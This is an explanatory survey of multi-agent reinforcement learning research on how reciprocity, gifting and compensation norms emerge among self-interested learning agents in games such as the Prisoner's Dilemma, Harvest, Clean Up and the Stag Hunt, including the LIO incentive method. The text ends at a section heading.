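# How reciprocity and compensation norms emerge among learning agents

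## The problem: learners who gain by leaving the work to others

Reciprocity and compensation norms are shared patterns of behaviour in which members of a group return one another's favours or compensate those who take on burdens for the rest. Human groups have many such norms. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several learning programs share an environment, study whether and how artificial agents can develop them when each agent learns only to raise its own reward.

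In a social dilemma, each agent can gain by not contributing, yet all do better if all contribute than if none does. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of farmers who routinely feed antibiotics to their animals. Each farmer benefits, but resistance to antibiotics grows for everyone. People often resolve such dilemmas through norms and institutions, but Willis and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether artificial agents will have anything similar. Without it, an agent that succeeds in learning to maximize its own reward will learn not to contribute.

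### How two learners end up defecting

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of its later rewards. Its policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, depending on what the agent observes. Learning makes actions that bring more reward than usual more likely and the others less likely. The agent usually tries to increase a discounted total, in which a reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on, with γ a little below 1. An independent learner learns from its own reward alone and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings.

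The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest social dilemma. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below (A's first) come from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Each is zero or negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

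If B cooperates, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Either way, A does better by 1 if it defects. The same holds for B, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected payoff is −pq − 3p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to 2q − p − 2. So cooperating lowers A's expected payoff by 1, while B's cooperation raises it by 2.

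Suppose both agents start by cooperating half the time, for an expected payoff of −1.5 each. A tries both actions, finds that cooperating does worse, and lowers p to 0.4. That change alone raises A's payoff by 0.1. But B does the same and lowers q to 0.4, which lowers A's payoff by 0.2. Both now get −1.6. Each later step lowers both payoffs again, until both agents always defect and get −2. Neither learner makes a mistake at any step, and neither can trace its losses to its own actions, because the 0.2 loss always comes from the other agent's change, which an independent learner sees as a change in its environment.

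Repeated play makes cooperation sustainable, but independent learners can still fail to achieve it. When two agents meet repeatedly, each can play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's last move. Two agents that do so get −1 per round, and neither gains by abandoning the strategy if the future matters enough to them. Foerster and colleagues let each learner condition its choice on the previous round, which is the memory tit-for-tat requires, and set γ to 0.96. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners still averaged −1.98 per round.

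These learners miss reciprocity because it benefits them only when their partner already practises it. Suppose A's partner reacts only to A's last move, and let d be the increase in the partner's probability of cooperating when A cooperates rather than defects. Cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2d, worth 1.92d after discounting, so A gains only if d is above roughly 0.52. Tit-for-tat has a d of 1. A partner with random starting habits has a d that is as likely to be negative as positive, so A usually does better by defecting, and the partner learns the same about A. Foerster and colleagues attribute part of the problem to independent learners treating the other agent as a static part of the environment. Their updates ignore how their own conduct affects what the other agent learns.

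### Clean Up and Harvest

Cooperating in a sequential social dilemma takes a course of behaviour over many time steps, rather than the single choice it takes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agent has to learn how to carry out that behaviour before it can "decide" to cooperate. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) described two such simulated worlds that later work has often reused. Both are grids on which five agents move about, see only the area around them, and earn a reward of 1 for every apple they collect.

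In Clean Up, apples grow in a field fed by a separate river. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly, until at a certain level of waste none grow. Each episode begins just past that level. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but it earns nothing for doing so and cannot pick apples while it is at the river.

In Harvest, the chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain nearby. At each step, it is 5% with three or more nearby apples, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. If a group picks every apple in a patch, none grow back there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

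In Clean Up, a public goods dilemma, some agents must sacrifice something to provide a good that all share. In Harvest, a commons dilemma, every agent must take less than it could. The difference matters for compensation because cleaning is a visible act that another agent can reward when it happens, whereas not picking an apple is much harder to see, let alone value. In both, reciprocity stretches over time and is hard to define, since there is no single move to copy. Eccles and colleagues chose these games for that reason in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019).

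To check whether such a world is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues compare the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Mutual cooperation must yield a higher payoff than mutual defection, and a higher payoff than being a cooperator whom defectors exploit. Agents must also be tempted to defect by "greed", "fear" or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed means that defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating when many others cooperate, and fear means that it does so when few others cooperate.

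Independent learners trained with the standard algorithm that Hughes and colleagues used as their baseline found no good outcome for the group in either world. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) give more recent figures in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of these and other environments with somewhat different settings (for instance, apples in Harvest grow back more slowly). They trained agents on their own reward only, on a common reward that adds up everyone's, and on mixtures of the two. In the halfway mixture, an apple that another agent picks counts half as much as one's own.

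| Average return | Own reward only | Halfway | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1780 | 970 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 283 | 420 |

The zero in Clean Up has two causes. The first is that in this version at least three agents must clean before any apples grow. A learner that tries cleaning while the others do not gets no reward, so trial and error gives it no reason to continue. The second is greed, because a learner earns more by staying among the apples if enough others clean.

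In Harvest, cooperation fails through fear of being exploited. Guo and colleagues found that an agent does better by showing restraint if all the others do too. But a single defector can do severe damage by taking the last apple of a patch, which then never recovers. The defector also eats the apples that restrained agents leave, so once some agents defect, the rest no longer benefit from restraint.

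Apart from the incentives, the delay between an action and its harm creates a second difficulty. An agent is rewarded as soon as it picks an apple, while the damage comes later and falls on everybody. Even an agent with every reason to preserve the patch must connect the bare ground to a choice it made long before. Hughes and colleagues treat this problem of credit assignment as half of what makes these dilemmas hard. It also means that a failure to cooperate in Clean Up or Harvest does not by itself prove that cooperating would have been against the agent's interest. Jaques and colleagues note in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that in their versions of both games even exploited cooperators get more reward than agents do when all defect, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma the exploited cooperator does worst of all.

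### Gifts, payments, compensation, reciprocity and norms

One family of remedies lets agents give reward to each other. If the giver loses exactly what the receiver gains, the transfer is zero-sum and doesn't itself change the group's total reward. The group then gains only if the agents change what they do.

A gift is a transfer with no condition attached. If A gives B 0.5 in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever B does, B is richer but still gains 1 by defecting. A payment for an action depends on what the receiver did. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that learn a function for setting such payments, which takes in the other agents' actions and gives each of them a reward. The paid action need not be useful to anyone but the payer.

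Compensation is narrower. It is a transfer that depends on the receiver having borne a cost that benefits others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B's cooperation costs B 1 and brings A 2, so any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off than mutual defection. If A defects and pays 1.5 while B cooperates, each ends on −1.5 instead of −2. If both cooperate and compensate each other, the payments cancel and both get −1. But once B has cooperated, A would gain 1.5 by not paying, so a working mechanism has to ensure that the payment is made as well as that the work is done.

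Reciprocity means choosing one's own actions in light of another's, and it needs no transfer. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) draw the usual distinction between direct reciprocity, which is cooperating with those who cooperated with us, and indirect reciprocity, which is cooperating with those who cooperated with others. The indirect form needs some record of past conduct, such as a reputation.

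In a 1986 article on the evolution of norms, the political scientist Robert Axelrod wrote that a norm exists in a group to the extent that its members usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), argues that behaviour alone is not enough. Most people brush their teeth every morning, but this is a habit rather than a norm, because they would continue even if their neighbours stopped. Bicchieri sets four conditions for a norm. People know of the rule and the situations it covers (contingency). They expect enough others to follow it (empirical expectations). They believe that enough others expect them to follow it too, and may punish them if they don't (normative expectations). They prefer to follow it provided that those expectations hold (conditional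 preference).

A norm can exist even where nobody visibly complies with it. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no one could put them under an obligation by offering help. An observer would have seen very little reciprocity, but the norm of reciprocity explains why they worked at night.

On Bicchieri's account, a norm turns a mixed-motive game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game, in which each player cooperates as long as it expects the others to and goes back to defecting if that expectation fails. This suggests a way to test for norms among learning agents, which can't be asked what they expect. A researcher can change how the other agents behave and see whether an agent's behaviour changes with theirs, or break the pattern and see whether the others respond. From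 here on, "norm" means a pattern of behaviour that a group shares, expects of its members and upholds by how it responds to them. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar definition, with approval and disapproval as the response. If one agent always cleans and another always picks, they have a division of labour, and whether it is also a norm depends on what happens when the cleaner stops.

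Calling a pattern a norm does not imply that it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* observes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. A norm's useful function is also usually not the reason it arose.

### What "emergent" requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that the norms most worth studying are those that arise from individuals' interactions without planning or design. The corresponding test for learning agents is whether they learn the pattern without anyone having written it into their rewards. Foerster and colleagues make this distinction about several earlier algorithms, which reciprocated only because their designers had coded reciprocity in.

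Few mechanisms fully pass the test. Hughes and colleagues reduce an agent's reward whenever it earns more or less than the others, so the agents start with a preference for equality and learn only to clean or punish. Vinitsky and colleagues build in a motive to punish whatever the group punishes, but leave open what that will be. Orzan and colleagues supply the norm as a fixed rule for who earns a good reputation, and their agents learn whether to act on it. It seems more useful to ask what the designers built into each mechanism and what the agents had to learn than to decide whether to call the result emergent.

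### Welfare and freedom

The usual measure of success is collective welfare, the sum of all agents' environmental rewards. These are the rewards from the game itself, before any gifts, payments or penalties between agents. The sum ignores how rewards are divided. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is −4 when both agents defect and −3 when one exploits the other, so exploitation scores higher than mutual defection.

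Agents could also reach high welfare by giving up everything that makes them separate agents. They would lose the freedom to keep their own rewards, choose their own actions, and refuse deals. An agent can lose one of these freedoms without losing the others.

Under a common reward, agents pool everything they earn. This does not always serve the group best. In Clean Up, the group scored 970 with all rewards pooled and 1780 with half pooled, though the runs behind the higher figure varied widely. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded from the pool has trouble telling which of its actions earned anything, and can benefit from the work of others without contributing. Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward an agent can keep while still gaining from contributing.

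An agent may instead keep its reward but agree to a contract that prescribes its actions. Willis and colleagues prefer agreements that only redistribute reward, partly because prescribed actions are harder to specify and enforce.

In Yang and colleagues' work, agents cannot reject an incentive that another agent gives them. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A pays B 1.1 to cooperate but keeps defecting. B now does best to cooperate and ends on −1.9, which is 0.1 better than without the payment, while A ends on −1.1. If B could refuse the payment, it might hold out for a larger share, but an agent that simply learns from whatever reward it receives will cooperate for the extra 0.1.

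## Giving reward away as an action

The simplest way to let learning agents reward one another is to add an action that gives some reward to nearby agents, alongside actions such as moving and picking apples. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this "gifting" and presented their work as the first on learning agents that can deliberately change one another's rewards. The agents used an ordinary learning algorithm to learn whether and when to give, rather than following a prescribed rule.

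### Three budget rules

Lupu and Precup compared three rules for where a gift comes from.

| Rule | Cost to the giver | Limit on giving |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The full value of the gift | None |
| Fixed budget | Nothing | 40 units per episode |
| Replenishable budget | Nothing | 1 unit for every two apples the giver has picked |

An agent cannot spend its budget on itself, and the gifts it receives do not refill the budget. Under both budget rules, a gift adds to the group's total reward, so if budgets are large enough, agents could trade gifts and neglect the apples. Under the zero-sum rule, a gift immediately leaves the giver worse off, so it benefits the giver only if it changes what the other agents do later.

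### Ten agents in Harvest

Lupu and Precup tested the rules in a version of Harvest with ten agents and 1,000-step episodes. Each agent also has a tagging beam, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Tagging earns nothing directly, but it leaves fewer competitors for the apples. The gifting beam has the same range and splits a gift of 1 equally among all the agents it reaches. Agents look identical, so a giver cannot pick out a particular agent to reward, and a receiver cannot tell who gave the gift.

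Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. The agent picks a random action with probability ε, which starts at 1 and falls during training. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimate.

For about 1,000 episodes, the three gifting groups and a group without gifts did equally well. Then the group without gifts and both budget groups became greedy and stripped the map of apples. Their returns stayed low from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. The zero-sum group's returns dipped slightly, recovered almost at once, and reached their best level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. The reported returns count gifts as well as apples, so if anything they overstate how well the budget groups did.

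The other groups eventually caught up, and all four finished with about the same equality between agents and the same number of agents in play. So zero-sum gifting prevented a long collapse during training but did not improve the final outcome. The evidence is fairly limited, since each curve averages only four sets of training parameters.

### Was it reciprocity?

The gifts themselves probably did not cause the recovery, since all four groups recovered by tagging. Julien Perolat and colleagues, who introduced this version of Harvest in 2017, had already found that agents without gifts escape the collapse by tagging one another until few enough remain for the apples to keep growing back. The zero-sum agents learned to do this earlier, which Lupu and Precup attribute to the reward an agent loses when it gives.

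Because some actions are random, every agent sometimes fires its gifting beam, even if it has learned not to. Under the zero-sum rule, the agent loses 1 reward each time this happens with anyone in range. It can't prevent these accidents, but it can tag the agents in front of it so that nobody is there to receive a gift. It therefore has a reason to practise tagging well before apples run short. The agent can also learn from the penalty how far the two beams reach, because the penalty applies only when somebody is in range. Under the budget rules, giving doesn't change the giver's reward, so the agent has much less to learn from.

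The firing rates fit this account. For most of the time that the other groups were struggling, zero-sum agents fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, and less than half as often as agents with budgets. Yet they had more of their rivals out of play, so their aim must have been better.

Lupu and Precup believe that the agents also used gifts to encourage restraint in one another. They took agents saved at different points in training and ran them with both beams disabled, without retraining them. Every group still ended up greedy, but between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 the zero-sum agents were slower to become so, and at times they left isolated apples alone.

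This is possible, but the test doesn't show it. Zero-sum agents had also trained with fewer active rivals, because tagging had taken so many out of play, and an agent that leaves an apple on the tree is less likely to lose it when fewer others can take it. A more telling experiment, which Lupu and Precup do not report, would replace the gifting beam with one that subtracts 1 from its user's reward whenever another agent is in range but gives nothing to anyone. If that group also avoided the collapse, the gifts would be irrelevant.

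The paper cites two conditions from evolutionary biology for reciprocal altruism, in which an organism helps another to its own detriment and can expect help in return. There must be many opportunities to help and some way to identify cheaters, who take help and never return it. Harvest meets the first condition but not the second, because its agents are identical and cannot recognise a cheater. Giving agents visible identities would fix that, though each agent might then have to learn a separate gifting policy for every other agent. In the experiments, gifting fell towards zero under all three rules. Agents with budgets still chose the gifting action now and then, but only as a way of doing nothing once the budget was empty. The zero-sum group kept its high returns after it stopped giving.

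### Why the gifts disappear

A short proof explains the decline, at least for games that last a single round. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, consider any game with N agents in which each agent i chooses an ordinary action and, at the same moment, a gift gᵢ of zero or more. The other agents share the gift equally. If uᵢ is what agent i earns from the game itself, its payoff is

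uᵢ − gᵢ + (sum of the other agents' gifts) / (N − 1).

Suppose agent i keeps its ordinary action but gives nothing. The first term stays the same because gifts don't affect the game, and the last term stays the same because it depends only on the other agents. The middle term rises from −gᵢ to zero, so agent i gains exactly gᵢ. This is true whatever the other agents do, so giving nothing *strictly dominates* giving something.

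Giving is strictly dominated, so no agent gives in a Nash equilibrium. Without gifts, the payoffs are those of the original game. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding gifts doesn't change the game's pure-strategy equilibria (those without randomisation). In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium however large a gift the agents can make.

The proof relies on the gift arriving too late to influence anybody. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites it for the claim that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria, but that claim is too broad if it includes games with many steps. In Clean Up, for instance, one agent could clean only for as long as another had recently given it something. Gifts would then lead to more cleaning, and the giver would get fewer apples if it stopped giving. Wang and colleagues themselves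 note that repeated play may create new equilibria in which one agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift. The question for repeated games is whether independent learners ever find such an arrangement.

### Gifts during learning: the Stag Hunt

Gifts can affect which of several equilibria the agents reach, even if the gifts fall to zero at equilibrium. Wang and colleagues studied this in the Stag Hunt, where two agents each choose to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. If both hunt, each gets 2. A forager gets 1 whatever the other does. An agent that hunts alone gets a penalty r, which they set at −2, −6 or −10 for low, medium and high risk.

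Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has no reason to abandon a partner that hunts. Its only reason to forage is the fear that its partner will not hunt. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria, and both agents do better when both hunt. But hunting is the better choice for an agent only if its partner hunts with a probability above (1 − r)/(2 − r), which is 75% at low risk, 87.5% at medium risk and about 92% at high risk. Agents that start with random habits usually hunt less often than this, so they learn to forage.

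Wang and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-networks from 1,024 random starting points, with and without the option to give a zero-sum gift of 10. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with both agents hunting.

| Stag Hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, three agents | 7.8% | 12.1% |
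| Medium risk, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, ten repeated rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting was most dangerous. At low risk they seem to have done slight harm, a drop of 3.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra actions making exploration harder, but the drop is less than two standard errors, so it may be chance. The gains at medium and high risk are far too large to be chance. Still, at every level of risk, roughly four out of five pairs with gifts ended up foraging, and the benefit shrank as the group grew. Wang and colleagues also found that the gift has to grow with the risk to help at all.

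To explain the gains, Wang and colleagues modelled learning as a dynamical system, a set of equations that determines where the agents go from any starting point. The starting points that lead to a given equilibrium form its *basin of attraction*. Gifts enlarged the basin of mutual hunting at all three levels of risk, and larger gifts enlarged it more. They describe this as risk reduction, because a gift from A makes it safer for B to hunt.

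That explanation doesn't quite fit the paper's own model. The agents choose at the same moment, so B receives A's gift whether B hunts or forages. On average, the gift adds the same amount to B's reward for either choice, so it doesn't change how B compares them. Instead, the reward B loses by making its own gifts affects what it learns.

Suppose that at medium risk each agent hunts without giving 60% of the time and forages without giving 20% of the time. The remaining 20% of the time it gives 10, split equally between hunting and foraging. Each agent's partner then hunts 70% of the time, so hunting earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4 on average, while foraging earns 1. Without gifts, both agents would gradually forage more often.

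But each agent also loses 2 per round on average by giving, which brings its overall average down to −1.98 (leaving out the gifts it receives, which cancel). The two actions without a gift both beat this average, hunting by 1.58 and foraging by 2.98. The learning rule strengthens an action according to this advantage *multiplied by how often the agent takes it*. The product is 0.95 for hunting and 0.60 for foraging, so the agent's preference shifts towards hunting, although foraging yields more reward.

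The boost fades as the agents stop giving, so hunting has to pass the 87.5% mark before it disappears. The boost also favours foraging if the agents mostly forage to begin with. Gifts help on balance because, without them, many starting points where the agents already lean towards hunting would still lead to foraging. In this model, an action that destroyed 10 units of the agent's own reward would work just as well as giving them away.

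The trained agents are noisier than the model, and the gifts they received may have affected what they learned. They learn from individual rounds, and an agent that hunts alone gets 4 instead of −6 if its partner happens to give 10 in that round. Foraging in that round would have earned it 11, but it doesn't observe that. A few such rounds early on might be enough to keep it hunting. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the receiver's gain or the giver's loss was responsible.

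The results for the repeated game do not establish reciprocity either. Each agent could see the other's most recent action, so in principle it could have learned to hunt in return for a gift. Wang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and do not report whether any agent learned to do this.

### Later tests

Later experiments have mostly been less favourable to gifting. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) tested zero-sum and replenishable gifts in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used in the previous section. Over 20 runs, agents with either type of gift converged to mutual defection, which is worse for the pair than choosing at random.

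Christoffersen and colleagues tested gifting in a somewhat more favorable setting. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, agents could give gifts in an extra step after choosing to cooperate or defect, so a gift could have rewarded cooperation. Agents that could give gifts still ended up with welfare as poor as that of agents trained without gifting. The proof would lead us to expect this, since the cooperation has already happened by the extra step and giving can only lower the giver's own reward.

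In Harvest, Phan and colleagues found little of the advantage reported in 2020. With six agents, gifting did about as well as plain independent learning. With twelve, it did slightly better, but then declined as agents tagged one another to get the apples for themselves. Like Lupu and Precup's agents, these had a tagging beam, but they learned by directly adjusting the probability of each action. Such an agent can avoid losing reward through gifts by giving less often, so it has less need to learn tagging to prevent that loss. This may be why the benefit largely disappeared, although the episodes were also shorter and other settings differed.

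The most recent test, *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026), used Q-learning agents built on simulated quantum circuits and ran each setting 15 times. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with zero-sum gifts soon stopped giving and defected, while agents with a fixed budget of 10 cooperated for brief spells. In a low-risk repeated Stag Hunt, zero-sum agents never learned to respond to cooperation by hunting, and agents with the fixed budget partly succeeded. The agents in these experiments could not observe one another's gifting actions, so a gift appeared only as a change in the receiver's reward.

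The size of the gifts is one reason for caution about the failures. Kölle and colleagues used a value of 1, as Lupu and Precup had. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out that several methods use this value without analysing whether it suits the game. The size could well matter in the Stag Hunt, where larger gifts did better. It matters less in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where no size of gift changes the equilibrium.

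Even when giving reward away would benefit an agent, the agent may not discover this. Yang and colleagues note that a gift influences the receiver only after the receiver has learned from it, which usually takes many episodes, whereas standard reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. They tested agents with an extra giving action in a game where one agent must take a small penalty so that another can collect a large reward. Some runs succeeded, but the results varied widely. In Clean Up, similar agents learned to clean and then competed for the apples.

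Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, show how serious such learning problems can be even without a conflict of interest. Two agents share a single key. Each earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open, so an agent should leave the key for the other after using it. The gift is a key rather than reward, and an agent loses nothing by giving it. Neither agent can tell whether the other has left the key for it. All the algorithms they first tried achieved the shared reward less often than agents acting at random. Simple policy-gradient agents did much better once they could see their own previous action, but more specialised multi-agent methods still failed.

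### From gifts to compensation

A gift is compensation only if it depends on the receiver having given something up for others. Lupu and Precup's rules allow this. An agent could save its gifts for agents that have just left the last apple in a patch unpicked. But it would have to notice the restraint, and the agent it rewarded would have to connect the gift with that restraint. The giver would also have to benefit enough from the restraint later to make the gift worthwhile.

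Making gifts more valuable does not ensure that recipients reciprocate. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning, includes a game in which a raw token turns into three better ones when a player gives it away. If the recipient sends one of the three back, that token also triples, leaving the first player with three tokens and the recipient with two. Both gain from the exchange, but the first player has to trust the recipient, who can keep all three.

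Agents can also direct gifts at particular agents. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward among itself and the others according to an estimate of its relationship with each of them. These gifts are conditional, because the receiver's share changes with that relationship, but they are not payments for a specific piece of work. Yang and colleagues come closer to such payments by separating them from the agent's ordinary actions and training each agent to set them according to how they change what the receiver learns.

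## Learning what to pay another agent

Yang and colleagues named their method Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy, which chooses its actions, and a separate neural network, the *incentive function*, which sets the rewards it gives other agents. At every step, all the agents first choose their actions. Each incentive function then takes in its agent's view of the game and the others' actions, and gives each of the others a reward of zero or more. The policy learns from all the rewards the agent receives, whether from the environment or from other agents. The incentive function learns from how its rewards change what the receivers learn, and how that affects its own agent's reward from the environment.

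### The lever and the door

Yang and colleagues designed a game called the Escape Room to isolate the problem. In the two-player version, each agent begins at a start position and can move to a lever or a door. The door opens only if one agent is at the lever. An agent that goes through the door gets a reward of 10, and the episode ends. Pulling the lever gives a reward of −1, as does any move when nobody is at the lever. The highest possible total is 9, with one agent getting −1 and the other 10.

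Without payments, an agent that goes to the lever earns 1 less than it would by staying put. An agent that goes to the door earns 10q − (1 − q) on average, where q is the probability that the other agent pulls the lever, so going to the door beats staying put when q is above 1/11. Two independent learners therefore both stop going to the lever, and they end up either going to the closed door or staying put. Ordinary learners did both in the experiments, and their combined return was negative.

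Any payment between 1 and 10 for pulling the lever would count as compensation and leave both agents better off than that. Suppose A has an extra action that sends 2 to B, and A sees B's choice before acting. If B pulls the lever and A then pays, A ends the episode with 2 less than if it hadn't paid, because B has already pulled. Any effect on B's later behaviour comes too late for A's learning algorithm to attribute it to the payment, so the algorithm treats paying as a pure loss.

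One comparison supports this diagnosis. In a version of the game where only A can leave, Yang and colleagues tested an agent that kept its way of paying fixed over many of the receiver's episodes, then learned from its average reward in test episodes. It could pay only through the ordinary extra action, but its horizon was long enough to include the receiver's learning. It learned to pay, though much more slowly than LIO, while an agent that learned within single episodes stayed at the worst outcome. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the longer horizon, because the agent with that horizon also had a partner with a simpler and faster learning method.

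### One round of learning

LIO deals with the delay by including the receiver's update in the payer's calculation. Each round of training runs as follows.

1. The agents play an episode, paying one another as they go.
2. Each agent updates its policy, counting the payments it received as reward.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function in the direction that would have raised its own environmental reward in the second episode.
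5. The next round starts from the new policies and incentive functions.

When Yang and colleagues tried a variant that reused the first episode for step 4 instead of running a second one, the payer earned less and paid more than it needed to.

In step 4, agent i tries to maximise

(i's expected discounted environmental reward in the second episode) − α × (the discounted total of what i paid in the first).

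The number α determines how heavily the cost counts. The payments i receives do not appear, since its policy has already learned from them. There is also a good practical reason to leave them out. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a related method. When they let received payments count towards what an agent learned about paying, the agents rewarded one another excessively, regardless of what anyone did.

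To adjust its incentive function, the agent needs the gradient of this objective, which is the direction in which to change the network's weights so that the objective rises fastest. The cost part is easy, because the agent can calculate its own payments. The reward part has to go through the other agents. For each receiver j, it is the product of two factors:

(how j's updated policy changes with i's payments) × (how i's reward changes with j's updated policy).

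The agent adds up these products over all the receivers.

The first factor comes from j's learning rule. Reinforcement learning makes each action j took more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, and i's payments are part of that return. So a larger payment for an action makes j more likely to repeat it, by an amount proportional to j's learning rate. The second factor is an ordinary policy gradient, except that it combines j's actions with i's rewards. It measures whether i does better when j takes an action more often. If j's action has no effect on i's rewards, this factor is zero, and only the cost of paying remains, so the payment shrinks.

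In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both factors are constants. Suppose A pays B x for cooperating and y for defecting. Cooperating lowers B's own payoff by 1, so B's net gain from cooperating rather than defecting is x − y − 1. Each update changes B's probability of cooperating by β(x − y − 1), where β is the learning rate. Each unit added to x therefore raises the updated probability by β, and each unit added to y lowers it by β. B's cooperation raises A's payoff by 2. Multiplying the factors gives a gradient of 2β for x and −2β for y, however often the two agents currently cooperate.

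A's payment for cooperation thus rises, and its payment for defection falls, until the gap between them exceeds 1. From then on, B cooperates more after every update. B's payments have the same effect on A, and Yang and colleagues use this to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. The proof requires both agents to pay. If only one does, only the other learns to cooperate. In 20 training runs that estimated gradients from play instead of calculating them exactly, pairs of LIO agents came close to the cooperative payoff of −1 each.

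### What the payer knows and what it pays

The first factor requires A to know how B learns. In the basic version of LIO, each agent has a perfect model of the others' policies and updates. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version, in which an agent fits a model of the other's policy to the actions it observes, then simulates the update. This version solved the Escape Room with two and three agents, but more slowly than the basic version. The agent still has to observe or estimate what the other sees and what reward it gets, and has to know that the other learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that rational payment requires these observations anyway. That may be true of how LIO sets payments, but a person can pay a cleaner without knowing what the cleaner sees or how the cleaner learns.

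The payments also have a cap and a price, both of which the designers chose.

| Game | Largest payment per step | Weight on the cost (α) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Escape Room | 2 | 1, applied at a tenth of the usual learning rate | 20 |
| Clean Up | 2 | 0.0001 | 5 |

Yang and colleagues set the caps on payments high enough that a payment could outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. A cap also protects the receiver. Li, Zhang and colleagues show in *PIMbot* (2026) that an adversary that can send unlimited false payments can overwhelm the other rewards and stall the receiver's learning.

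Only a LIO agent's incentive function bears the cost of its payments. The justification is that the policy doesn't control the payments, so it shouldn't be penalised for them. This design also gets around the problem that A would gain by not paying once B has cooperated. A LIO agent in effect can't go back on its offers, because its policy doesn't choose the payment and its incentive function follows a formula that changes only a little from one round to the next.

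Paying another agent costs the payer much less than the word "payment" suggests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it costs nothing, so nothing prevents A from paying up to 3 for cooperation that is worth 2 to it. In Clean Up, a payment of 1 counts in the incentive function as a loss of one ten-thousandth of an apple. Yang and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to α, the weight on this cost. If α is too large, payments fall to zero before either agent has learned what effect they have, and if it is zero, agents may make large payments that achieve nothing.

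An example from the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests why α has to be so small. Suppose that B cooperates half the time and has a learning rate of 0.001. If A raises its payment for cooperation by 0.1, and the full payment is deducted from its reward, it loses an extra 0.05 per round. B's probability of cooperating rises by an extra 0.0001 at the next update, which is worth 0.0002 per round to A, so the cost is 250 times the benefit. In reality the benefit would build up, because B keeps its changed policy and goes on learning, but LIO's objective counts only the effect of the next update. A tiny α partly makes up for this short horizon. Yang and colleagues suggest, for future work, following the receiver through several updates and adapting the cost during training. For now, the experiments are better evidence that agents can learn whom to pay, and for what, than that they would do so if they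 bore the full cost.

### Results in the Escape Room

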